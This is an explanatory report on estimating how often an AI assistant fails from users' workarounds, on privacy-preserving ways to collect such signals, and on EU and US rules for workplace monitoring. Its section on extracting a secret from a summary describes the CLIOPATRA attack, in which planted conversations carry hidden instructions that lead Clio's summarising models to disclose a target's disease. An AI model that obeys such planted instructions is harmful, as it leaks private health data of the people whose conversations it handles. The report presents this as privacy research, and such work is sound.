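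Suppose auditors find 80 failures, and 24 of them are among the 120 that users had double-checked. Users therefore caught 30% of the failures the auditors found. If they caught the same share of all failures, the total is 120 × 80 / 24, or 400. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* uses the same formula, which multiplies the number of cases in one source by the number in the other and divides by the number that appear in both.

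If the overlap were 48 instead of 24, users would seem to have caught 60% of failures, and the estimate would fall to 200. That estimate might be correct, or it could be too low because the auditors concentrated on sessions that users had already questioned, which would inflate the overlap. If the auditors had avoided sessions that someone had already checked, the overlap might have been 12 and the estimate 800.

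Official records can depend on one another. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, on workplace deaths in Norway, gives the example of a death reported to the police and the labour inspectorate. The physician who examines the body probably hears that the death was work-related and records it that way, so the same death enters several registers. Formulas that treat those registers as independent will underestimate the total.

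Users and auditors can produce the same bias without communicating, because both find obvious errors more easily. Suppose 200 of the 400 failures are obvious and 200 are subtle.

| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Found by users | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Found by auditors | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Found by both | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Estimate | 200 | 200 | 300 |

Here the two groups work independently of each other within each kind of failure, yet the combined estimate is 100 too low. Estimating each kind separately corrects this if the analyst can tell the two kinds apart, but it can't account for failures that neither group would recognise, such as an invented source that looks genuine to everyone.

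Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on AI agents' incomplete logs, where the true number of actions was known. Theodoro simultaneously interrupted the two systems that relayed the logs, then estimated how many actions had gone unrecorded. When the estimate also used a record of the final state of the agents' working environment, its 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. Without that record, the range contained the true number in only 10 of those runs, because the two logs tended to lose the same actions.

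An estimate can be wrong without showing any sign of it. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs a fifth more likely to lose actions that the final state could not show. The 95% range then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. Users' side channels could cause a similar error. If clerks ask a colleague about the hardest invoices, the log will lack the reactions that the analyst needs.

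Three further points come from *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review that includes nine capture-recapture studies:

- **Unconfirmed flags inflate the total.** The estimate rises by a factor of one divided by the PPV. If the accounts department used all 1,080 flagged sessions instead of the 120 confirmed failures, it would estimate 3,600 failures instead of 400.
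- **Missed matches also inflate it.** If the analyst failed to link six of the 24 shared failures because the spreadsheet lacked a session number, the estimate would rise to 533.
- **A third source helps to detect dependence.** Analysts can then test whether two sources overlap more than they should. Even so, they cannot estimate a dependence that involves all three at once.

### Choosing the audit at random

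The design of a random audit solves the problem of dependence. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues call this kind of audit an anchor stream in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025). They studied breast cancer patients in Atlanta, where hospitals' reports of recurrences might be incomplete. Researchers drew a random sample of 200 patients without regard to those reports and examined their medical records. The sample would be representative no matter why the hospitals missed recurrences.

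The accounts department could similarly audit a random 2,000 of its 10,000 sessions. It would expect to find the 80 failures from the earlier example, including 24 that users had also double-checked. The methods that Doerfler and colleagues describe then give three estimates of the total number of failures.

| Method | Estimated failures | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between users and auditors, with a correction for small numbers | 391 | 279–503 |
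| Audit alone: 4% of 10,000 | 400 | 323–477 |
| The 120 known failures, plus an estimate of the rest from the audit | 400 | 335–465 |

The overlap formula is the least precise because it ignores the number of sessions that the auditors examined. The last method counts the 120 known failures without scaling them. It then multiplies the 56 failures that only the auditors found by five, because they sampled one session in five, and estimates that users missed 280. Classical capture-recapture is therefore a poor way to use a random audit. It is more useful when both sources already exist and neither is random, such as double-checks and customer complaints, but dependence between the sources is then a serious risk.

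The audit sample should be drawn after clerks have finished their own checking. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends the same order for disease testing, with the random sample drawn after voluntary testing has closed, so that being selected doesn't affect who comes forward. Clerks who knew which sessions the auditors would read might check those more carefully, or leave the checking to the auditors. The auditors should also not know which sessions clerks had double-checked, because they might look harder for errors in those.

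All these estimates assume that the auditors recognise every failure in the sessions they read. If they miss a quarter of the failures, the audit's estimate will be a quarter too low.

### Separating failures from habit, policy and taste

A change in the trace rate can be easier to interpret than its level. Suppose a model update doubles the accounts department's failure rate from 4% to 8% while s and f stay the same. The share of sessions that users double-check rises from 10.8% to 11.6%. Dividing this 0.8-point increase by s − f (0.2) gives the correct 4-point increase in the failure rate. An analyst who wrongly put f at 9% would still get 3.8 points, because the error affects the estimates both before and after the update and largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

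The comparison still needs a lot of data. With 10,000 sessions both before and after the update, the 95% range for the increase would be about −0.4 to 8.4 points, so the department could not rule out zero increase even though failures had doubled. The narrow trace would give a range of about 1.7 to 6.3 points, which excludes zero.

A simple before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the update from the effects of anything else that happened at the time. Clerks may check more at the end of the financial year, or because a manager has sent a memo about accuracy. At the Mayo Clinic, for example, a rise in overrides coincided with the end of universal masking.

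**A staggered rollout** helps separate the effect of an update from events that affect every department. The deployer updates some departments in March and the rest in April, ideally in random order, because managers might otherwise start with the most enthusiastic departments, which may check differently. Suppose that in March the double-check rate rises from 10.8% to 12.4% in the updated departments and from 10.8% to 11.6% in those still waiting. The 0.8-point rise in the waiting departments reflects the season, the memo or some other shared cause. Only the additional 0.8 points in the updated departments are evidence about the update.

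**A task that the assistant doesn't touch** can serve as a control when every department gets the update at once. For example, if the clerks also add up petty cash receipts by hand and start checking those totals more often too, a new policy or a general increase in caution is a better explanation than the update. But this control can hide a real effect, because clerks who have just discovered a serious error by the assistant may become more careful with everything, including petty cash.

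Taste is harder to separate, because an update can change an assistant's style and its accuracy together. An analyst can have auditors identify correct outputs from before and after the update, then compare how often users edited them. If users edited correct outputs more often after the update, f has risen, perhaps because they dislike the new layout. The analyst can also compare users' edits to figures with their edits to wording, since a new style should affect the wording much more.

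### Borrowing a method from drug safety

Prescription records, like an assistant's log, show what people did but often not why. Researchers use prescription sequence symmetry analysis to infer a drug's side effects from what doctors prescribe next. For example, ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs, can cause a dry cough.

The researchers find everyone who started both an ACE inhibitor and a cough medicine within a set period, such as a year. They count how many people started the cough medicine after the ACE inhibitor and how many started it before. If neither drug influences the use of the other, the two counts should be about equal. If 300 people started the cough medicine afterwards and 200 started it before, the ratio of 1.5 suggests that the ACE inhibitor may be causing coughs.

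Everyone in the analysis took both drugs, so stable traits, such as a tendency to visit the doctor, cannot easily explain the difference in order. Trends in a drug's popularity can, because if cough medicine were becoming more popular, more people would start it later in the period whatever else they took. Researchers therefore divide the observed ratio by the ratio that such trends alone would produce.

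A deployer could use the same method to study when people take up a workaround. It would find everyone who began using both the assistant for supplier totals and a manual reconciliation spreadsheet within the same 90 days. If 90 people started the spreadsheet after the assistant and 60 started it before, the ratio would be 1.5. If the spreadsheet's growing popularity alone would produce a ratio of 1.2, the adjusted ratio would be 1.5 divided by 1.2, or 1.25.

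The analysis should include only each person's first use of each tool. Within a session, a check has to come after the output it checks, so the order is the same whether the person is checking out of careful habit or in response to errors.

The result would be a lead to investigate rather than a failure rate. The same pattern would appear without any errors if everyone were required to reconcile the assistant's totals. It would also appear if people who already had a good spreadsheet tended to avoid the assistant, because fewer people would then start using the assistant after the spreadsheet.

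### When sensitivity and false alarms shift

The correction formula and the comparisons over time work only if s and f stay the same or the analyst knows how they have changed. According to the review of French databases, sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) both vary with the people in the sample, though epidemiologists once tended to treat them as fixed properties of a test. For instance, a hospital is more likely to record certain infections in pregnant patients, so a search of its records will catch a larger share of the cases in that group.

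Sensitivity depends on the kinds of errors an assistant makes, so it can change when the model improves. In the earlier example, users caught half of the 200 obvious failures and a tenth of the 200 subtle ones. Suppose an update removes all the obvious failures and leaves the subtle ones. The true failure rate falls from 4% to 2%, and s falls from 30% to 10%, the same as f. Users now double-check 10% of sessions, whether or not the assistant has failed. An analyst who kept the old values of s and f would estimate a failure rate of zero.

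The false-alarm rate is more likely to change with the users and their instructions. It may rise when a manager tells everyone to check more, when new staff arrive or when a button makes exporting easier, and it may fall near a deadline. If people become less vigilant, s and f may both fall.

*The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues, 2024) tracked how often hospital staff used ten workarounds. Some rates stayed stable, while others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously. The researchers used historical documents to identify incidents that had influenced these rates. They also found that workers seemed to adopt a workaround when they each needed it, rather than all together after one person discovered it. A deployer therefore can't assume a habit began on a single date, and should keep its own record of model updates, interface changes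 and new policies.

Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each of two models before applying one set of rates to both, and a deployer could do the same before and after an update. But small samples will miss important changes. With about 40 failures in each sample of 1,000 sessions, the department could not reliably detect a fall in s from 30% to 20%. Finding no clear difference between two such samples would not justify keeping the old rates. A deployer that can label only 1,000 sessions after each update would do better to estimate the failure rate directly from those labels and use the narrow trace between updates to choose which sessions to investigate.

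## How can the signal be collected without reading people's work?

The provider of an AI assistant sees the conversation, while the deployer sees the exported files and the final record. When the accounts clerk accepts a summary and then corrects it in a spreadsheet, the provider's log contains the wrong totals and an acceptance, while the deployer's files contain the right totals and no sign of the AI's error. If the clerk pastes a figure into another tool, such as a personal chatbot, to check it, that step may not appear in either place.

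Joining the two logs is the most informative step an analyst can take. With a shared session number, the analyst can compare the assistant's total with the clerk's, see how soon it changed and check the invoice to find out which was right. Joining the logs is also the most intrusive step, because the combined record would show what each clerk asked, how long they took, which errors they missed and what each supplier charged. In a hospital, it would include patients' diagnoses.

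A deployer can keep much of the benefit by automating the comparison and storing only the result. Software on the clerk's computer could record "total changed within ten minutes" and discard both figures. An analyst would then know how often clerks changed totals, but not what the totals were.

The main ways of collecting evidence are listed here from least to most revealing.

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes |
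|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports and short interviews | Failures that users noticed, and their reasons for a workaround | Whatever the user chooses to tell |
| Counts kept on the user's device | A change in how often a known trace occurs | Group totals |
| Event types without content | Sequences, such as an export followed by an edit | When and how each person works |
| AI-written summaries of grouped conversations | Common problems that nobody had thought to count | The subjects people discuss, and sometimes personal details |
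| Full transcripts | What went wrong, including errors the user missed | Everything the user typed, including facts about other people |

### Asking the user

A deployer could put a button marked "I had to correct this" beside each answer, or ask a random sample of users at the end of a session whether they had changed any figures. Asking a random sample gives a better estimate of how common corrections are, because few people volunteer feedback. A short interview on the same day can establish why a figure changed, as it did for hospital orders. These methods don't require anyone to read the user's work, but they cannot reveal a failure that the user missed.

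An interview exposes more about a participant if the researcher links it to other data. Anthropic tells participants in its Anthropic Interviewer studies that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use its assistant, Claude. A deployer that plans to do this should say so before the interview, since people may agree to answer questions but not want their answers compared with their logs.

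### Counting on the user's device

In federated analytics, which Google introduced in 2020, the raw data stays on people's devices. According to Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, each device responds to a query with a short message containing only the information needed to answer it. Cryptography can hide even these messages, so that the server can compute their sum without being able to read any one of them.

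Google's *Sharing our latest differential privacy milestones and advancements* reports that the company used privacy-protected device data to find the causes of crashes in its Google Home app. A crash is unmistakable, but a wrong total looks like a correct one, so the deployer must decide in advance which user actions to count as possible signs of an error.

Totals can also reveal what one person did. If a team's weekly count of double-checks rises from seven to eight when a new clerk joins, and nobody else's behaviour has changed, the manager knows that the clerk double-checked once. Differential privacy prevents such deductions by adding random noise, which sets a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data.

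To define it, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, compare two datasets that are identical except for one record. Because of the noise, an analysis could produce many different results from either dataset. The analysis is differentially private if, for every set of possible results:

probability with one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability with the other + δ

The inequality must hold with the two datasets in either order. ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions, often zero. When δ is zero, an ε of 0.04 lets one record change the probability of a result by at most about 4%. An ε of 1 allows a change by a factor of about 2.7, and an ε of 25 allows a factor of about 72 billion.

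### Randomised response

Devices can add the noise before sending any data. Suppose 10,000 devices each record whether the user double-checked the assistant's latest answer. Each device reports the truth with probability 0.75 and the opposite otherwise. A device whose user double-checked is three times as likely to report "yes" as one whose user did not, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

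If the true rate of double-checking is p, the share of devices that report "yes" will on average be:

q = 0.75 × p + 0.25 × (1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5 × p

A true rate of 10.8% therefore appears as 30.4%. Nearly three-quarters of those "yes" reports are false, which is why no single report proves much about its sender. The analyst recovers the true rate by reversing the calculation:

p = (q − 0.25) / 0.5 = (0.304 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.108

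This resembles the correction for failure rates, but here the analyst knows the error rates exactly, because the designer chose them.

Randomising users' reports protects their privacy but makes the estimate less precise. With 10,000 truthful reports, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points either way. With 10,000 randomised reports, it would be about 1.8 points, and the analyst would need reports from nearly 88,000 users to reduce it to 0.6.

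Suppose double-checking rises from 10.8% to 13% after an update to the assistant, measured in two separate samples of 10,000 users. If all users reported truthfully, the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.9 points, so the analyst could detect the 2.2-point rise. With randomised reports, the margin is about 2.6 points, and the analyst can no longer tell the rise from chance. In a company with only 200 users, the margin for a single estimate would be about 13 points, too wide for the method to be useful.

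Asking the same question repeatedly weakens the protection. If a device added fresh noise to each answer about whether the user keeps a private spreadsheet, for example, the majority of 21 answers would be right more than 99% of the time. The deployer therefore has to limit how often it asks, or have the device repeat its first randomised answer.

Adding the noise to the total is much more accurate (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*). At the same ε, a total of 1,080 double-checks would typically change by about one. But somebody has to hold the true answers until they have added them up.

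### Event types without content

An event log can record that a user accepted an answer, exported it and edited a number, with the time of each action but no text or figures. Because the events are in order, an analyst can look for a specific sequence, such as a user pasting a total and soon changing it. The analyst can also compare each user's actions with that user's past behaviour.

The log can't show whether the edit corrected an error or added a late credit note. A manager could also use it to see who started late, who worked slowly and who accepted 20 summaries in a minute. Replacing names with codes offers little protection in a small office, where colleagues know who was working on Tuesday evening.

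Publishing only group totals helps, but people can sometimes work out an individual's figure by subtraction. If a department reports 41 exports for all ten clerks and 38 for the nine on the day shift, readers can tell that the night clerk made three.

### How Clio groups conversations

Counts and event logs are of little use for a problem that nobody has thought of. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find unexpected patterns in conversations with Claude without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

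1. A model reads each conversation and notes certain features, such as the task the user wanted done, leaving out private information.
2. Software converts these notes into lists of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings are close together, and groups the neighbours.
3. A model examines a sample from each group and writes a title and short description, again without private information.
4. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones.
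5. Analysts explore the groups on a map or as a tree, and can colour them by other features, such as how often Claude refused a request.

To protect privacy, Clio also drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still includes private information. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 19,476 invented conversations, it identified their topics with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

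Clio could in principle produce a group described as "users ask for invoice totals to be recalculated", which would be a good lead. But it analyses only conversations, so it would not count corrections that a clerk makes in a spreadsheet without telling the assistant. Anthropic also left business customers out of the published results, so an employer cannot rely on those results to learn about its own assistant.

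### What outside researchers learned from it

Anthropic has since renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, each of which studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that friction between users and Claude was common, and that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. Grouped summaries can therefore reveal some of the relevant behaviour, if it shows in the conversation.

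The results depend heavily on how researchers word their questions, and mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. Researchers looking for hidden failures could easily make this mistake. They can avoid it by allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

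Anthropic also advises against using the size of a group to measure how common a behaviour is, because two runs on the same data will form different groups. Multiple-choice questions are better for counting. Their answers still need checking, since the 2024 accuracy tests covered the subjects of conversations, not judgements about Claude's behaviour. A deployer could use grouped summaries to find a possible failure, then label a sample of sessions by hand to see whether the failure was real.

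### Extracting a secret from a summary

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions to leave out private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed how an attacker could defeat these protections. They ran a local copy of Clio on public conversations mixed with invented medical ones. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's disease.

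The attacker wrote 49 fake conversations containing those details so that Clio would group them with the target's conversation. Each also contained hidden instructions for Clio's models to include the disease in the group's description. The minimum group size was 50, so Clio kept the group only if it included the target's conversation.

When the copy ran on Claude models and 1,000 public conversations, the best version of the attack identified the disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the known details alone. A more cautious version, which answered only when a published description matched the target, gave an answer for 17% of targets and was right every time. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, it still extracted the disease for 2%.

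Annamalai and colleagues gave the automated privacy check 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. More than half received the highest privacy score.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical against its own studies. It publishes the sampling period only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations, and random sampling from so much traffic would pick up few of them. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and they could not, but they received finished groups and so had no chance to plant anything.

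Anthropic's argument is fairly persuasive for a large provider, but much weaker for an employer that summarised one department's conversations. The attack works better on small collections, and a colleague may already know who handles which supplier or patient and when the analysis will run.

### Summaries with a formal guarantee

Google's Urania offers a mathematical privacy guarantee that does not depend on a model's discretion. Like Clio, it groups similar conversations, but it uses a differentially private method to find the centre of each group. It adds noise to the group sizes and skips groups that seem too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the group's description from the most frequent keywords alone, so instructions hidden in a conversation cannot make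 it repeat a secret.

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania with very weak privacy settings. At an ε of 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. At an ε of 50, the range was 58% to 100%. The protection thus depends on the chosen ε, and calling a system differentially private does not by itself guarantee much.

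Google has used Urania on real conversations with a far stricter privacy setting, a total ε of at most 0.04. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to create or edit images. One feature it measured was the "full reprompt", in which a user discards an image and makes the same or nearly the same request again. This is close to a workaround trace, but people may also repeat a request because they want another version of an image they like.

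Noise matters less in such a large sample. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that strict privacy can make Urania's groups close to random on smaller datasets. In its alternative method, a model proposes categories directly from noisy keyword counts, then sorts the conversations into them. As privacy becomes stricter, the categories become broader but remain coherent. With complete privacy, the model would receive no keywords and would have to invent the categories from general knowledge. These might look sensible, but they would not be based on the failures that had occurred.

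Google can also count true answers without giving its staff access to them. Phones encrypt data and send it to a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server that runs only approved, publicly listed code. A model there answers a fixed question about each transcript, and only noisy totals leave the environment. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe how the Recorder app on Pixel phones uses this method with an ε of 1 for users who have opted in. Their published example sorts recordings by topic, but they suggest questions such as "is the user frustrated?" and say that a model could check the accuracy of the app's summaries in the same way.

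An employer could in principle use such hardware to join the assistant's log to the spreadsheet and release only the number of corrected totals, but Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of the processing or the length of the encrypted data could reveal something about its contents. Their guarantee covers only a single upload, so it doesn't protect a person unless the designers control how often that person's device uploads.

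### Why rare, serious failures suffer most

Differential privacy hides the effect of any one person's data on the result, even if that person suffered a disaster. Suppose the assistant sends a payment to the wrong account for five of 10,000 users, and each device uses randomised response to report whether this happened. The five cases would raise the expected number of "yes" reports from 2,500 to about 2,502, but chance alone could easily move the actual number by 85 in either direction.

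Adding noise to the total distorts the count less. At an ε of 1, the noise would usually change the count by no more than three, so an analyst might notice five cases but not just one. However, the analyst would first have to ask about wrong payments.

Systems that derive their own categories need more cases. Cohen and colleagues suppress rare keywords because they could identify someone. Tucker-Ray and colleagues excluded groups of fewer than 50 conversations. Even in their sample of 2.1 million, a failure that occurred once in 50,000 conversations would appear 42 times, too few for a group of its own. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is "not useful" for identifying rare patterns, even consequential ones.

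A minimum group size doesn't account for severity, so fifty complaints about tone could form a group but one deleted payroll file could not. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after the Imperial College specialists linked one group to a popular open-source project. This should improve privacy, but it will hide more of the uncommon failures.

When Anthropic looks for serious misuse, it removes some of these protections. Its safety runs in 2024 had no minimum group size, and a small number of authorised staff could trace the results to individual accounts. An employer investigating a wrong payment would likewise need to see the actual session, but it is hard to get that session without collecting everyone else's.

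### A small consenting panel

Full transcripts can reveal failures that the user never noticed, but they also expose more than the user may realise, even with names removed. Annamalai and colleagues found that models told to leave out identifying details still included the person's gender in more than half of their notes on invented medical conversations, and the disease in 39% to 73%.

A deployer can limit that exposure by collecting transcripts only from a panel of people who agree to it. Members would let researchers link their conversations to their exports and interview them about changes the same day. Members should be able to withhold any session before a researcher sees it. Software should also mask the details of suppliers, patients and other people who never agreed to take part.

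Suppose 100 clerks each share 50 sessions. If 4% of sessions fail, these 5,000 sessions will include about 200 failures. Independent reviewers can find out how many of the failures led to a double-check, and how often clerks double-checked sound answers. The deployer could then collect only event counts from everyone else, with the reviewers' findings as some evidence of what those counts mean.

The panel is still too small to find rare failures reliably. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has about a 39% chance of appearing in the panel's 5,000. The deployer can cover more sessions by asking for consent one incident at a time. When software on any employee's device detects an unusual trace, such as a reversed payment followed by manual re-entry, it could ask the employee for permission to share only that session. One Claude Code user similarly helped Anthropic by sending it five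 conversations that had gone wrong.

One well-understood case can also show the deployer exactly what to count on everyone's devices. If a panel member finds that the assistant ignores credit notes, each device could count the invoices with credit notes whose totals users had corrected, and report that number without sending the invoices. This would work for a failure that is rare among employees as a whole but common in one kind of task.

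Volunteers may differ from their colleagues, and people who know that researchers will read their sessions may check more carefully. Even a very large set of shared conversations can be unrepresentative. Anthropic had its outside partners test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of shared chats, where they could read the originals. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. A deployer should therefore recruit panel members from each department and kind of task, and check a few sessions from people outside the panel, with their permission, before applying the panel's results to everyone.

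## What do law and workplace trust require?

An employer that links an assistant's log to its clerks' spreadsheets is processing personal data about its staff, and usually about patients, customers or suppliers too. In the European Union, all these people have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In the United States, federal privacy law protects patients far better than it protects the staff who handle their records.

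### Purpose and minimum data in the EU

Two of the seven principles in the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* matter most here. Under purpose limitation, an organisation may use personal data only for a specific purpose, which it must disclose when it collects the data. Under data minimisation, it may process only what that purpose requires. An employer that records changed totals to find the assistant's errors therefore can't simply reuse the records to rank clerks by speed. If a count of changed totals would be enough, the employer has no good reason to keep transcripts.

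Many employers already hold logs that they collected for security or billing. IDPC's *Data Protection for Organisations*, a guide from Malta's data-protection authority, quotes a provision that treats reusing data for statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation applies certain safeguards. Estimating a failure rate should qualify. But according to a GDPR recital, statistical results are aggregates, and nobody should use them or the underlying data to support decisions about a particular person. Looking up which clerk exports the most therefore falls outside the provision.

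An organisation must also carry out an impact assessment before processing data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. EU regulators have published nine warning signs of high risk and advise that two are usually enough to require an assessment. Joining the two logs meets at least three, because it monitors people systematically, combines separate datasets and involves employees, who can't easily object. In a hospital, the use of health data would be a fourth.

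Processing health data also requires a separate legal ground, such as a national law on the quality and safety of care. A clinician cannot consent on a patient's behalf. Since July 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed deployers to process health data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. That exception would not cover a general search for wrong doses or missing symptoms.

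### Why employees' consent is weak ground

The *WP29 opinion on data processing at work*, written by the EU's data-protection regulators in 2017, warns that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent". An employee is unlikely to feel able to refuse without fear of harmful consequences, according to legal publisher Mondaq's summary of the regulators' consent guidelines. Employers therefore usually have to rely on another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest in finding errors, which they must weigh against employees' rights. Public hospitals generally can't use legitimate interest as a ground for their official tasks.

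Asking for consent and then relying on a different legal ground is risky too. The law firm Birketts describes how the Greek regulator fined the accountancy firm PwC over its handling of employee data. PwC had given staff the impression that it relied on their consent when it was relying on another ground.

Employees' consent is sometimes valid. AKD's *Litigation Chamber rules on validity of employee consent under GDPR* reports that a data-protection authority found an employee had consented freely despite the imbalance of power. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) give the example of a film crew in an office, where staff can validly consent to being filmed if those who decline get an equivalent desk elsewhere and suffer no penalty. A panel of clerks could validly consent to sharing their sessions if they could refuse without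 any disadvantage and, ideally, without their managers learning who had refused.

### Works councils

*Art. 88 GDPR*, as published by GDPR.eu, lets member states set more specific rules for employees' data by law or collective agreement. These rules must protect employees' dignity and fundamental rights, with particular regard to monitoring systems at work (DATUREX's copy of the article).

In Germany, employees' elected works council has a right of co-determination over technology that monitors their behaviour or performance. German courts apply this right to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An employer that wanted to log exports by user would therefore need the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board. Elsewhere, employee representatives may have only a right to information or consultation. A review of ten member states for the German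 foundation FES found that countries differ sharply and that workplace data rights are widely under-enforced.

A works council can negotiate protections that a single clerk could not, such as a ban on using correction counts in appraisals. FES also considers workers' representatives better placed to enforce data rights, because they have more expertise and resources. But collective agreements on employee data must still comply with the GDPR's basic protections, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024.

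The GDPR may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on amendments. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026), they want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. Those standards could affect event logs that identify clerks only by number.

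The original proposal would also make it easier for employers to refuse people's requests to see their own data. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* argues that this would weaken workers' main tool for transparency. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports that the European Trade Union Institute, in a study, also expects the proposal to weaken employees' data rights. If a manager blamed a clerk because of a log, the clerk would need to see that log to answer the accusation.

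### Monitoring duties under the AI Act

The AI Act requires some organisations to monitor AI in use, but only if the system is high-risk. High-risk systems include AI for recruiting or evaluating staff, and AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An assistant that adds up invoices would not normally be high-risk, but a separate AI program that evaluated clerks' performance using their corrections to the assistant's errors would be.

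The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. They must keep any of the system's logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

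The European Commission's *Article 72* gives providers a matching duty to collect and analyse data, which may come from deployers, on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this should help providers learn from experience and correct faults in time. Workaround counts would suit that aim, but neither article requires them, and the logs that deployers must keep would not cover the clerk's spreadsheet.

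*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the deployers' duties from August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the applicable date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

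It is less clear when providers must start monitoring, because Article 72 is in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone. The tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the article as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. This probably makes little practical difference, because the amendment postponed both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that providers must monitor it against. The European Commission gives December 2027 as the start of the obligations for the listed uses. It must publish guidance and a voluntary template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

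None of these duties permits an employer to read people's work, because the amended Act confirms that data-protection law still applies. Since February 2025, employers have also been barred from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines count typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the meaning of written text. An employer could therefore search messages for frustrated wording, if the GDPR allowed it, but could not use AI to infer frustration from how hard or fast a clerk was typing.

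### Patient data and safety reports in the US

HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and the contractors that handle patients' information for them. A hospital may use that information to improve the quality of care without asking each patient, but it must use only the minimum necessary. A company that supplies an AI scribe and handles patient data for the hospital may use the data only as its contract and the law allow. HIPAA does not cover the employment records a hospital holds as an employer, so in a log of edited notes it protects the patient much more than the nurse.

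The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 offers staff more protection. Hospitals and clinicians can report errors to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses them. According to the US health department (HHS), the resulting material is privileged and confidential so that people can examine errors without fear of increased liability. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it without permission can face a civil penalty (Federal Register, 2008). The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing someone for making such a report in good faith.

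This protection does not cover original medical records or information that exists separately from the safety reporting system. A court could probably still obtain an AI's draft and the signed note, while a patient safety organisation's analysis of why clinicians had changed the doses could be privileged. HHS's *Guidance for Patient Safety Rule* summarises guidance from 2016 on what is protected and on how hospitals can still meet their other reporting obligations.

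A supplier also could not use the law to hide faults that it must report. A patient safety organisation in the same group as a company regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must agree to disclose protected material to the FDA when required. The accounts clerk has no comparable protection, because the Act covers only health care.

### Why people hide their workarounds

An employee who pastes supplier data into a personal chatbot may discover the assistant's error and break company policy at the same time. If the employer can punish the breach, the employee has good reason not to report the error. Most employees in the global study mentioned earlier had hidden their use of AI.

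Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) describes how this happened in a Chinese mobile phone factory. Student researchers who joined the production lines found that workers knew faster ways to do their jobs but hid them whenever managers could see. When Bernstein had curtains put up around some of the lines, their output rose by roughly 10 to 15%. The workers had needed somewhere to use and refine their own methods, rather than closer supervision. The managers' open view of the floor had misled them about how people worked.

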